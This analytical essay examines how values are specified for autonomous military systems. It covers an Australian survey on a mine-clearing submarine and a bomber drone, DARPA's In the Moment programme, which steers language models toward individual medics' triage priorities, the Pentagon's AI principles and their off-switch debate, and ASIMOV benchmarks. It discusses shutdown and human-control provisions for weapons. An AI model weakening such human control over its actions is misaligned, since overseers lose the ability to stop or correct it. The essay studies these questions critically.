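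Most of the discussion was about a drone that plants trees, a vessel that clears mines, and a drone that bombs targets. The researchers kept the vessel and the bomber, partly to compare a defensive system with an offensive one. The participants' most important values for the bomber included trust, distinction, control, reliability, and accountability. They suggested logging the drone's decisions, having it contact a human before attacking, and releasing videos for outside review. They also noticed that waiting for a human slows the drone's response, and concluded that this conflict came mainly from distrust of autonomous systems, not from technical limits.

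The researchers partly shaped these values by giving the participants a list of examples taken from existing guidelines. The researchers also wrote some of the features themselves. The seven they finally offered for the bomber include a clasp for spreading seeds, probably left over from the tree-planting drone. None of the seven would directly improve the bomber's ability to tell fighters from civilians, although distinction was on the participants' list.

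Agreeing on the options may be harder when the people involved are already in conflict. De Ruijter, Tuit and Mouter (2025), in *Beyond face validity*, applied the method to an entrenched transport dispute. The stakeholders could not agree on the survey's design, so the researchers made it very long to satisfy everyone, and respondents were relatively dissatisfied with it. Weapons manufacturers and campaigners for a ban would probably find it at least as hard to agree on which options to include.

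### A submarine that asks permission when in doubt

The respondents came from an online panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the Australian population in gender, age and education. Respondents read in the invitation, *Autonomous systems study*, that the submarine would take about ten minutes and the drone about five. Every feature had a price, and the budget covered about a quarter of what was on offer. A meter turned red when a design went over budget, and respondents could not submit a design in that state.

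The basic submarine detonates a mine on its own if it is 99% sure that it has found one. Respondents could improve it by moving four sliders, which added human control, sonar sensors, parts from Australia and its allies, or batteries. Each slider had four positions. For human control, they chose as follows:

| Level of human control | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None (fully autonomous) | 31% |
| Permission required below 99% certainty | 61% |
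| Permission always required | 6% |
| Permission always required, plus hourly monitoring | 1% |

People left human control at the lowest setting more often than any of the other three values. By comparison, 24% added no Australian or allied parts and 22% added no sensors.

The 61% seem to have wanted a modest amount of human control, but the setting they chose may have added almost none. The basic submarine detonates on its own only when it is 99% sure. Taken literally, the second setting leaves those detonations to the submarine and brings in a person only for doubtful cases, when the basic model would presumably do nothing. On that reading, 92% of respondents let the submarine decide whenever it was confident, and only 7% wanted a person to approve every detonation. Their written comments suggest why. One respondent saw "not a great risk to people", since the submarine works deep underwater.

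Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used latent class cluster analysis to find groups of people with similar designs. This statistical method assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of choosing each option, and estimates the group sizes and probabilities that best explain the data. The analysis found four groups for the submarine. The largest, with 69% of respondents, improved all four values somewhat. Another 15% spent heavily on batteries and very little on human control, while 8% put human control far ahead of everything else. The remaining 9% hardly moved any slider.

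The researchers point out that those 9% may have had technical trouble, lacked interest or not taken the survey seriously. This group also makes up nearly a third of the 31% who added no human control, and without it that figure drops to about 24%. There is little sign that they were protesting against the submarine, because 33% of them had said they opposed autonomous military systems, the same share as in the whole sample.

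### A drone with about two extras

The basic drone finds and strikes targets by itself. Respondents read that it had been shown to hit the intended target in 98% of cases. Here they picked features from a list instead of using sliders. The cluster analysis found three groups, and the table gives the percentage of each group that bought each feature.

| Feature | Everyone | Group without human control (58% of people) | Communication group (23%) | Human control group (19%) |
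|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40 | 42 | 34 | 38 |
| Emergency communication system | 39 | 28 | 100 | 0 |
| Extra battery power | 32 | 45 | 0 | 29 |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28 | 0 | 42 | 99 |
| Geographical restriction | 26 | 30 | 16 | 23 |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18 | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| Swarm mode | 10 | 16 | 3 | 0 |

Participants added human control to the minesweeping submarine more often (69%) than to the bomber drone (28%), but this gap probably has more to do with how the tasks were set up than with which system people most wanted to control. The submarine's slider offered a small amount of human control, whereas drone designers had to buy the whole feature or do without it. The comments suggest that people cared more about controlling the drone, as many wrote that a human had to be involved because it would carry bombs over places where people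 live. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the tasks make the numbers hard to compare, and they base their comparison mainly on the comments.

The groups are also hard to interpret. The standard cluster model treats a person's choices as independent within each group. A budget breaks this assumption, because money spent on one feature can't be spent on another. The percentages in the table add up to 193, so people bought about two features each, and one purchase could easily rule out the next. Everyone in the communication group bought the communication system and nobody bought extra battery power, perhaps because they didn't care about batteries or because they couldn't afford both.

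### How opponents came to design a bomber

Before the design tasks, respondents were asked whether they supported developing autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target. 54% said they did, and 13% didn't know. Another 25% did not support them unless they were better than humans at this, and 8% did not support them even then. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues count both of these last groups as opposed, a third of the respondents. They observe that these opponents designed systems with very different degrees of human control, and conclude that the public's views are more nuanced than the academic and diplomatic debates.

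Three-quarters of these opponents, however, had attached a condition that the drone might have met, and only the 8% had ruled out an autonomous drone in advance. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons unless they outperform humans can consistently leave the drone autonomous if they think a 98% hit rate meets that condition.

Even those 8% had no way to reject the drone. If they bought no features, they got the basic model, a fully autonomous bomber, so a protest would have looked the same as enthusiasm for it. The method does not have to force a choice. In an earlier Dutch study of transport projects, participants who didn't want to choose could delegate the decision to an expert or to fellow citizens. An option to build no drone would have separated people who accepted the weapon from those who only wanted to make it less bad.

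People's answers to the direct question predicted their designs to some extent. The published percentages imply that about 52% of the opponents were in the group without human control, compared with about 63% of the supporters. That difference is small for two groups who had just given opposite answers, which supports the researchers' view that a yes-or-no question misses much of what people think. It doesn't show that the opponents had come to accept autonomous weapons.

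### What a purchase reveals

A purchase depends on prices as well as values. Suppose a respondent rates the importance of human control at 10 points, video recording at 6 and a spare battery at 5, and has $6 million to spend. Human control costs $6 million and the other two cost $3 million each. She buys the other two because they are worth 11 points together, although she values human control most. If the price of human control fell to $3 million, she would buy it and video recording, for a total of 16 points. Her values are the same in both cases, but a researcher who looked only at her purchases would conclude that human control had become more important to her.

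Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues consulted experts when setting the prices, to make the trade-offs realistic. This makes sense if the aim is to predict what the public would want a defence ministry to buy, because the ministry faces prices too. It works less well for finding out what people value, since a cheaper communication link could change the apparent ranking even if their values stayed the same. Researchers could test this by giving different respondents different prices. Some statistical methods also take the budget into account, such as the one Dekker, Koster and Mouter (2024) propose in *A micro-econometric framework for Participatory Value Evaluation*. The Australian team's cluster analysis describes which features people bought together, but does not separate the effect of their values from that of the prices.

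Anyone who regarded human control as non-negotiable would buy it first at any price they could afford. Since 28% bought it, probably no more than about that share considered it indispensable for this drone, apart from any who bought nothing in protest or misunderstood the feature. This result is more informative than a high average on a rating scale.

It is also difficult to work up the values hierarchy, from the requirement someone bought to the value behind it, because several values can lead to the same requirement. The researchers offered video recording mainly as a form of accountability, but respondents more often wanted it to settle disputes about what the drone had hit or to improve the drone. The researchers had treated human control as valuable in itself, but many respondents wanted it because they feared the machine would make mistakes, a problem better software might fix.

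Emergency communication may have been the most ambiguous feature. One buyer called it essential in cases of friendly fire. Others mentioned bushfires that had cut off their phones and internet, or remote areas with poor reception. Some of the 39% may therefore have been thinking about keeping Australians in touch during a disaster, which has little to do with how a drone should choose its targets.

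Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found these mismatches because they asked for written reasons and analysed those of 700 respondents. They present the mismatches as a finding, and conclude that the public may not see the same values in a feature as experts assign to it. Asking for reasons gives the study an advantage over surveys that collect only numbers, but the mismatches mean that the percentages in the table are not enough on their own to rank values.

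### Batteries, home-made parts and morality

Participants had to weigh human control against battery power and the national supply chain, all of which count as values under the study's broad definition. This is useful to a procurement officer, whose budget has to cover batteries as well as safeguards, but it mixes different kinds of reasons, which is a problem for anyone asking what a weapon morally ought to do.

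Some respondents added batteries and sensors to the submarine because they thought a machine that works properly is less likely to hurt anyone by accident. One respondent wanted more battery power for the drone so that a planned attack would not fail. Both choices count as favouring reliability, but the first was meant to prevent harm and the second to make sure an attack went ahead, and making a drone more reliable is good only if what it does is good.

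The preference for Australian parts depended heavily on politics and geography. Respondents mentioned jobs, the country's isolation and allies who might prove untrustworthy. This preference has probably grown since 2023. Defence Connect's *Public support for ADF remains steady as support for multinational engagement falls* (2026) reports that support for working with allies on defence was 20 per cent lower in a 2026 UNSW survey than the year before, and that the university named distrust of the United States as a key reason. A specification based on the 2023 answers might already need revising on this point, but it would be strange if the protection of civilians had to change with it.

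### What 98% leaves out

Respondents learned from the 98% figure how often the drone hits what it aims at, but not how often it aims at the right thing. A drone that mistakes a wedding convoy for a military one and destroys it has still hit its intended target. The participants in the design session had asked for evidence both that the drone could strike its targets and that it would not strike anything else.

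The figure also makes human control look less necessary. If the drone almost never misses, a respondent with money for about two features may reasonably prefer a battery or a camera. Respondents often made their trust conditional on performance, and one wrote that autonomy was fine "as long as the device is reliable and sensitive". If the figure had been 80%, many of them would probably have bought human control instead. The researchers could have tested this by showing different figures to different people, as Verdiesen did with descriptions of the drone near Mosul.

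The conditional opponents wanted the drone to be better than humans, so they also needed to know how often a human crew hits the intended target and how much human assistance would improve on 98%. Without those figures, they could not tell how much safety the safeguard they were paying for would add.

### The people under the drone

Boshuijzen-van Burken uses electric cars to explain why designers should consult widely (UNSW Canberra, 2023). The cars are quiet, which is pleasant for drivers but dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists who don't hear them coming. Some countries now require them to make a sound. She argues that a designer who thinks only of the driver misses several extremely important stakeholders.

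By that standard, the survey mostly consulted people on the side that would use the systems. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues identified citizens of hostile nations as stakeholders, and their method for choosing participants gives priority to the people a system affects. But they left out everyone outside Australia, along with serving members of the Australian Defence Force, because getting ethics approval would have taken longer than their funding allowed. They describe both omissions as limitations. Attempts to discuss the survey's design with some groups inside Australia, possibly including Indigenous people, also failed. Boshuijzen-van Burken has asked whether a drone should be able to recognise that it is flying over sacred land. Geographical restriction, which 26% of participants bought, might be one way to protect such land, but the people who could say where the sacred places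 are had little influence on the choices.

Some Australian respondents thought of themselves as people the drone might endanger as well as its owners. It was meant to counter threats to Australia, so they could imagine it overhead, and one worried that it might mistake a party boat for an attack. But people who expect the drone to protect them have different reasons to pay for safeguards than people who live near its targets. The researchers recommend repeating the survey in countries that are Australia's military partners, such as NATO members. That would show how much allies differ, but it would still leave out the people those allies might bomb.

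### What public debate can add and what secrecy prevents

Boshuijzen-van Burken sees the controversy over autonomous weapons as an opportunity for their designers. Politicians, campaigners and journalists already argue about these weapons, so designers can learn what worries people before they build anything. If designers ignore those worries, the public may reject the technology altogether. Her example is Google Glass, smart glasses whose maker did not consider their effect on people who felt the glasses violated their privacy.

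Secrecy makes this kind of learning much harder, because outsiders who cannot see a classified design can only discuss values in general terms. Commercial competition can have the same effect. Polarisation adds to the problem, because opponents of these weapons are loud, supporters are quieter and most people hardly speak at all. Boshuijzen-van Burken suspects that some military and campaign groups avoid meeting each other because they fear how others will label them.

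To work around secrecy, she suggests that researchers either talk to different groups separately, so that classified information does not pass between them, or discuss hypothetical systems, such as the submarine and drone in the survey. Hypothetical systems let the public take part, but they leave out important details, such as the exact settings of a weapon's sensors and thresholds. A government is unlikely to publish those settings for a real weapon, since an enemy could exploit them. Without them, citizens who ask for a reliable drone cannot judge whether the one their army is buying is reliable enough.

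The army may not have much influence over those settings either. *A robot with human values* (2025), an assessment of value sensitive design in a farm robot project, found that the method is less effective when another organisation supplies the technology, and armed forces buy many of their weapons from contractors. Boshuijzen-van Burken adds that defence procurement is slow and poorly suited to repeated redesign, and that the people who studied the values may have changed jobs by the time a prototype needs checking.

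Secrecy could also undermine video recording, the drone's most popular feature. Many of the 40% who chose it wanted proof that the drone had hit the right target or that their own side was not committing war crimes. The experts in the design session had suggested releasing the videos to outside reviewers, but the survey offered "video recordings of bombings" without specifying who could watch them. If the military classified the recordings, its engineers could still use them to improve the drone, but the public would have to trust the military's account of what they showed.

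## The In the Moment programme: copying the priorities of trusted decision-makers

The Australian team collected choices from almost 2,000 people, few of whom will ever command a drone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment, in which researchers instead set an algorithm to decide as one particular trusted person would. They began with medical triage (deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties) and added cybersecurity in 2025. They have not studied weapons, and DARPA has a separate programme, ASIMOV, on the ethics of military autonomous systems. But the same method could produce a value specification for a weapon, using values from chosen individuals instead of a theory, a legal text or a majority.

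The programme's method may have uses beyond medicine. DARPA's announcement of the programme, *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), lists combat alongside triage and disaster relief as work that often has no single right answer. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) suggests applying the method to rules of engagement.

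### Why copy a person?

Engineers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with answers that people agree are right. That doesn't work if two experienced officers would make different choices in the same situation. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, also argued against building one fixed attitude to risk into every system, because combat changes quickly and what commanders want depends on the situation.

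Turek borrowed the idea for another test from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies on a scan, so researchers check whether a computer's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. The analogy is imperfect because a surgeon may later find out which expert was closest to the organ's actual edge, but no similar check can show which casualty the medic ought to have treated first.

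Speed is another reason for the programme. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a pilot study for the programme, that some decisions have to be made within seconds, too fast for human oversight. An experienced medic also can't attend to forty people at once, but software with that medic's priorities could help less experienced people sort the casualties.

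### Measuring a medic

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers choose decision-making attributes on which experts differ.
2. They measure these attributes in a person by presenting difficult scenarios.
3. Engineers steer an algorithm to match the person's profile.
4. Researchers compute an alignment score, which states how closely the algorithm's decisions match the person's.
5. Professionals review decisions without knowing who or what made them, and say whether they would delegate to that decision-maker.

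DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names separate teams for measuring people, building algorithms and running the evaluation, so the builders do not evaluate their own algorithms. A fourth team advises on ethics, law and policy.

An attribute is something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's decision in a hard case, according to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*. Examples are the expert's values, how much information they need and how they handle uncertainty. There is no standard set, and the researchers have changed the attributes from one study to the next. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used these four:

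| Attribute | How far the medic gives priority to |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Patients who are not morally responsible for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | The medic's own safety during triage |
| Search or stay | Looking for more casualties over treating the present ones |

In one scenario that Cohn and colleagues describe, the participant plays a combat medic with two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Each choice indicates a high or low level of the attribute. A medic who usually tries to save as many lives as possible may not do so every time, so the researchers record how often the medic's choices fall at each level, as a probability distribution.

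The researchers estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. They asked far fewer, about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next. They then used a statistical method to draw a smooth curve through the answers, but the curve looks more precise than so few answers can justify.

### Steering the algorithm

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could adopt an attribute on request. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and utilitarianism. The researchers gave each model a written definition of an attribute and told it to decide like someone high or low on that attribute. In the most successful version, they ran the model five times with each instruction. They counted each answer as a vote for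 the option chosen if the model had been given the wanted instruction, and as a vote against that option if it had been given the opposite one.

The best model chose the intended answer 83% of the time when the target was high and 86% when it was low. Before steering, both figures were about 50%. However, the person who wrote each scenario also labelled its answers, for example as high fairness, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The labels were meant to be obvious from the definitions, so the result shows that a model can follow a definition, which is easier than deciding as a particular medic would.

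In the programme's newer system, which Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes, a simple formula makes the choice instead of the language model. The model only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the formula then selects the option nearest to the target. The target is a value specification that a reviewer can read. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) explains that it is a list of attributes with a number between 0 and 1 for each.

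### A thief and a bystander

*ALIGN* (2025) presents software for steering models in this way. One of its cases has two casualties, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. When the researchers set the model to a high level of moral desert, it treated the second person before the thief, on the ground that this person had more "moral merit".

Some invented details show how two attributes can conflict here. Suppose the thief is bleeding heavily and will probably die without immediate treatment. The bystander will survive a delay but may lose the use of a hand. A concern for saving the most lives favours the thief, and moral desert favours the bystander. The model rates the two options, and researchers have measured two medics:

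| | Saving the most lives | Moral desert |
|---|---|---|
| Option: treat the thief first | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Option: treat the bystander first | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Profile of medic A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Profile of medic B | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the formula uses straight-line distance, medic A's profile is 0.22 from treating the thief first and 0.85 from treating the bystander first. Medic B's profile is 0.94 and 0.20 from the same two options. Both algorithms match their medics correctly, but the one that copies A saves the thief and the one that copies B probably lets him die.

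For a medic whose profile is near the middle, a small measurement error can change who comes first. With a profile of 0.6 for saving lives and 0.5 for moral desert, the distance is 0.50 for the thief and 0.57 for the bystander, so the thief comes first. If the researchers had measured moral desert as 0.6, the distances would be 0.58 and 0.50, and the bystander would come first. A profile based on a dozen answers could easily be wrong by 0.1.

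The formula also differs from TNO's ethical goal function, which always ranks an option higher for having more of a value if everything else is equal. Here the best option is the one whose ratings most closely match the person's scores. For a medic who scores 0.5 on saving lives, the algorithm will rank an option rated 0.5 above one rated 0.9, even if the two are otherwise identical. This copies the medic faithfully, but it is a strange way to treat a value that the medic would presumably like to live up to more often.

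### What the alignment score compares

Cohn and colleagues compare the person's distribution with the algorithm's using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *p* be the share of the medic's choices at a given level of an attribute, *q* the share of the algorithm's choices at that level, and *m* the average of the two. Adding up over all levels gives

*D* = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

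If the two distributions are identical, *p*, *q* and *m* are equal at every level, so each logarithm is zero and *D* is zero. *D* increases as the distributions differ more, and a larger *D* indicates worse alignment.

This measure compares overall habits, so it can miss disagreements about individual patients. Suppose a medic saves the greatest number in eight cases out of ten and makes an exception in the other two because a child is hurt. An algorithm that also makes two exceptions, but in different cases and for no good reason, could have the same distribution of decisions. It would get a perfect score despite disagreeing with the medic in four of the ten cases.

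### Did a closer match increase trust?

In the first structured test, Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, and measured how much weight they gave to the number of lives saved and to patients' later quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers thought they had asked too few questions and that the scenarios were unclear, so they added a score showing how badly each casualty was injured.

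In the next study, alignment on the number of lives saved predicted trust and willingness to delegate, but alignment on quality of life did not. The researchers then developed a new way to measure these attributes and reanalysed the same data, and alignment on each attribute predicted both outcomes. The new method may well be better, since it estimates what each answer means from how other people respond instead of relying on experts' fixed scores. But trying a second method after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so the improvement needs confirmation from new participants.

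McVay and colleagues found some support with a different set of attributes. In their analysis, 64 military medical personnel rated aligned, misaligned and baseline algorithms. Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of 0.22 when the algorithm matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. These correlations account for only about 5% of the variation in trust, so other factors mattered much more.

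In their most striking result, participants chose the aligned algorithm over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. This matches the programme's target for its second phase, which Kitware gives as an increase from 60% to 85%. The result is compatible with the weak correlation, because someone who trusts one algorithm only slightly more than another will still pick it every time. The choices show which algorithm participants preferred, but participants couldn't keep the decision for themselves, and some might not have wanted to delegate to either algorithm.

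In the tests that Cohn and colleagues report, participants also didn't know whether they were judging a human or an AI system. This is good experimental practice because it separates the effect of the decisions from people's feelings about machines. But in real use, those feelings would affect trust. In the Dutch experiments, defence staff trusted an autonomous drone less than a human-operated one that had carried out the same attack.

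It is also uncertain how well a few scenarios capture a person's priorities. McVay and colleagues report that the attribute scores predicted what people did in a more realistic virtual reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. But the whole method depends on these attributes being identifiable and measurable, and in *SBIR*, a 2025 call for follow-up research, DARPA still asks applicants to validate that hypothesis.

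### The British trials

British and American scientists tested the method at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence science laboratory, Dstl, describes tests of four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and quantity of life. In a test of merit focus, a medic might have to choose between an injured attacker and the attacker's victim.

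The researchers measured each participant's priorities, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They then showed the participant decisions by a "lead medic" and asked whether the participant would delegate to this medic. The medic was an AI system set to match or contradict the participant's priorities, but the researchers revealed that it was AI only after the exercise. Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported in April that the analysis was still under way.

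### A shared bias would score well

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. People can be willing to do this simply because the algorithm agrees with them. If the medics in a unit tend to treat their own comrades before prisoners who are more badly hurt, an algorithm that matches them will do the same, and they will probably find its decisions sensible. It will do well on alignment, trust and delegation, but its decisions would violate the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

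In their pilot study, Smith and colleagues asked 263 civilians with no medical or triage training to judge decision-makers that made the same choices as they did or the opposite ones. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87, even though the civilians had no expertise to help them recognise good triage. The professionals may have had better reasons for their trust, but the trust ratings alone can't show that.

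DARPA would presumably answer that correctness cannot be the test, because the programme deals with decisions on which experts disagree. That is reasonable when the choice is between two defensible options. But experts who disagree about the best option can still agree that a third is unacceptable, and a profile might lead the algorithm to choose it. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised systems could amplify individual biases, for example by giving lower priority to patients with severe disabilities when the medic cares strongly about quality of life. They want official medical standards to limit what a profile can do.

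The choice of person matters just as much. Turek told the magazine Proto (2022) that deciding which humans should serve as models was itself a research question, and mentioned integrity and perceived benevolence as qualities that people look for in those they trust. None of the four attributes in the military study measures either quality. The aligned algorithm in that study was the one closest to the participant's own answers, so in effect each participant was the trusted expert. (Whether even a well-chosen expert has any special moral authority is a separate dispute.)

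Close alignment may also make the medic a weaker check on the algorithm. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed for the same article, pointed out that people in emergencies are especially prone to follow whatever an AI system recommends. A medic is more likely to question a recommendation that seems wrong, but if the algorithm makes the same mistakes the medic would, even its worst recommendations may seem normal.

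### What targeting would require

Suppose the drone in the hypothetical case is 80% confident that the truck beside the apartment block is a rocket launcher. It would hold fire if it copied a commander who wants 95% confidence, but attack if it copied one who is satisfied with 70%. The drone could have an excellent alignment score either way, and the residents' lives would depend on which commander's profile had been loaded. An army would have to decide who may serve as a model, how far profiles may differ and who is accountable for the result.

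Most triage choices concern which patient gets help first, but a list of possible strikes may include war crimes. Weapons software would therefore need something like Arkin's prohibitions to remove unlawful options before it looked for the closest match to the decision-maker's profile. It would also need to include holding fire as an option in every case.

The attributes would need to change too. Risk aversion could carry over if researchers separated the risk of hitting civilians from the risk of letting an enemy escape. Personal safety should probably not carry over, because a robot that copied a frightened soldier's priorities would lose the advantage Arkin claimed for machines, which is that they can wait without having to protect themselves.

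Getting the facts right would also matter much more for a weapon. In the triage scenarios, the researchers describe the casualties, but a weapon has to work out for itself who is in front of it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on the accuracy of an agent's beliefs and the actions available to it, as well as on whether it shares the user's values.

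Finally, willingness to delegate could not be the main test, because officers would be delegating decisions that mostly put other people at risk. Military lawyers and people from places where such weapons have been used could review the decisions as well, and be free to reject every decision-maker on offer. The researchers could also include a profile with a known bias, such as one that accepts weaker evidence against men of a certain age. If officers who share the bias readily delegate to that profile, the researchers will know that officers' trust is not enough to make a weapon safe to use.

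## The Pentagon's AI principles and the ASIMOV programme: turning stated values into tests

In the Moment copies one person's priorities, but an armed force also needs standards for everyone who builds, buys or uses a weapon. The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and DARPA is now trying to turn them into tests for autonomous weapons. The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

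### Whom the board consulted

The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board for AI principles in July 2018, and the work took 15 months. The supporting document to the board's *AI Principles* explains that the board planned three rounds of closed sessions with experts, each paired with a public session where anyone could comment. The first public session, planned for Harvard in January 2019, did not take place because the federal government had shut down and the board could not publish the legally required notice. The remaining public sessions were at Carnegie Mellon University in March and Stanford in April.

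The Defense Innovation Board considered the views of more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. The experts included AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control campaigners. Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, was one of the experts.

About two dozen people commented at Stanford, with up to five minutes each, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* (2019). A Pentagon lawyer spoke first and argued that the laws of war already apply to AI and that more accurate weapons would spare civilians. As C4ISRNET (2019) reported, several speakers disagreed. Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought semi-autonomous weapons could be just as accurate, and asked who would be accountable for a fully autonomous one. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman asked the board to distinguish between hitting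 the person a weapon aims at and aiming at the right person. (The 98% figure in the Australian survey covered only the first.)

The written comments also conflicted. The Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 17 contributors, many of them from defence and technology companies. One warned that too much caution would create strategic risks. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, wrote that none of the claimed humanitarian benefits of smart weapons requires full autonomy, since AI could, for example, be used to prevent attacks. The Arms Control Association wanted weapons to disarm themselves or return to base if they lost contact with their operators. Another contributor was concerned that the board seemed to have no Black or Hispanic members.

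The commenters were volunteers and weren't asked to rank anything, so their comments can't show what the American public thinks. Commenters can still alert the board to problems, as Suchman did. But the public sessions took place before the board began drafting, whereas more than 20 generals, admirals and senior officials had a session to "cross-examine" the draft. The board credits these officials with helping it refine the recommendations without compromising "mission effectiveness". The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that, at the final meeting, the board voted before members of the public were given two minutes each to speak.

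### The off switch

The Arms Control Association's proposal was specific enough for an engineer to build, but the principles did not include it. The board considered whether people should always be able to disable an AI system completely. In a footnote, it observes that the military may already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the Pentagon. Members debated the "off switch question" again at the final meeting, then approved all five principles unanimously.

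They settled on requiring that people or the system itself be able to shut down a system that shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior". This doesn't clearly cover a drone that has lost its radio link but otherwise works as its designers intended. Under the Arms Control Association's rule, that drone would have to return home.

The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* calls the two versions "just about identical", but some of the small changes matter for weapons:

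| Principle | The board's proposal | The Pentagon's version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Defence personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
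| Traceable | Technical experts understand the technology, with methods and data that they can audit | Relevant personnel do |
| Reliable | Define where the system may be used, and test its safety, security and robustness there | Define its uses, and test its safety, security and effectiveness for them |
| Governable | Detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, with human or automated shutdown | Detect and avoid unintended consequences, with the ability to shut the system down |

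Dropping "outcomes" from the first principle is probably the most important change, because a commander could accept responsibility for using an autonomous weapon but deny responsibility for what it hit. The last principle no longer specifies that shutdown may be human or automated, which leaves open whether a person must be able to shut the system down.

### Are the principles still in force?

The principles were still official policy in October 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, treats them as current in *Artificial Intelligence*. The GAO describes "Responsible AI" as the Pentagon's approach to implementing them, and says the department's chief digital and AI officer is responsible for overseeing it.

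In January 2026, however, the Pentagon issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. According to GAO, the strategy states that Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The term, which used to refer mainly to restraints the Pentagon placed on itself, now also covers removing restraints imposed by its suppliers.

By February 2026, the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, leaving few people to apply the principles (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials say the department's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its guidelines (NPR, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Even a fully staffed office would have trouble checking whether a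 drone is "governable", because the term is too general to test.

### What ASIMOV tries to measure

DARPA started ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to make the principles testable. Its contractors design benchmarks, or standard tests, to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons. Its name also refers to Isaac Asimov, whose stories are about robots that follow simple ethical laws with bad results.

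The call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asks contractors to break each of the five principles down into attributes, then into values, actions and behaviours, and finally into "observables" that evaluators can measure. DARPA's examples of observables follow the weapon's decision from start to finish:

| Stage | Examples of observables |
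|---|---|
| Sensing the target | Detection, identification, classification |
| Understanding the context | People and property nearby, no-strike list, weather, line of sight |
| Deciding whether to attack | Commander's intent, rules of engagement, estimated collateral damage, available alternatives, ability to disengage |

Testing a weapon against stated values takes more than watching whether it fires. A drone might spare a truck beside an apartment block because it detected the residents, or because it failed to detect the truck. DARPA therefore wants "test ports" that let evaluators see the weapon's intermediate steps. A manufacturer that keeps its software secret would have to give evaluators access to at least part of it.

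The result is a readiness level for each principle, modelled on the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. A weapon might reach level 6 for "reliable" and level 3 for "governable". Keeping the levels separate is sensible because a single average could hide the low level for "governable". But each level still combines many observables, and someone has to choose their weights.

### Scenarios of rising difficulty

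Contractors generate the scenarios by computer. Their software has to simulate what a weapon's cameras, infrared and laser sensors, and radar would pick up, so that evaluators can run many variations of a scene. They make the scenes harder by adding forces or enemy deception, weakening communications, or changing the rules of engagement. The second phase can include perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack, and orders that create dilemmas within the laws of war.

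Many of these complications make a scene harder by making the facts less certain. But the case of the drone watching the truck beside the apartment block would still be ethically hard if the truck were known to be a launcher. A scale of ethical difficulty has to rank this case against one where the right action would be obvious if the image were clear. Better sensors would solve only the second problem.

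DARPA judges the benchmarks themselves on three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of cases the benchmark can assess accurately. If it can assess 800 scenarios out of 1,000, its coverage is 80%, which is the target for the first phase. The second-phase target is 95%.
- **Repeatability** is how often the benchmark gives the correct level when the details of a case change slightly. The targets are 68% and then 95%.
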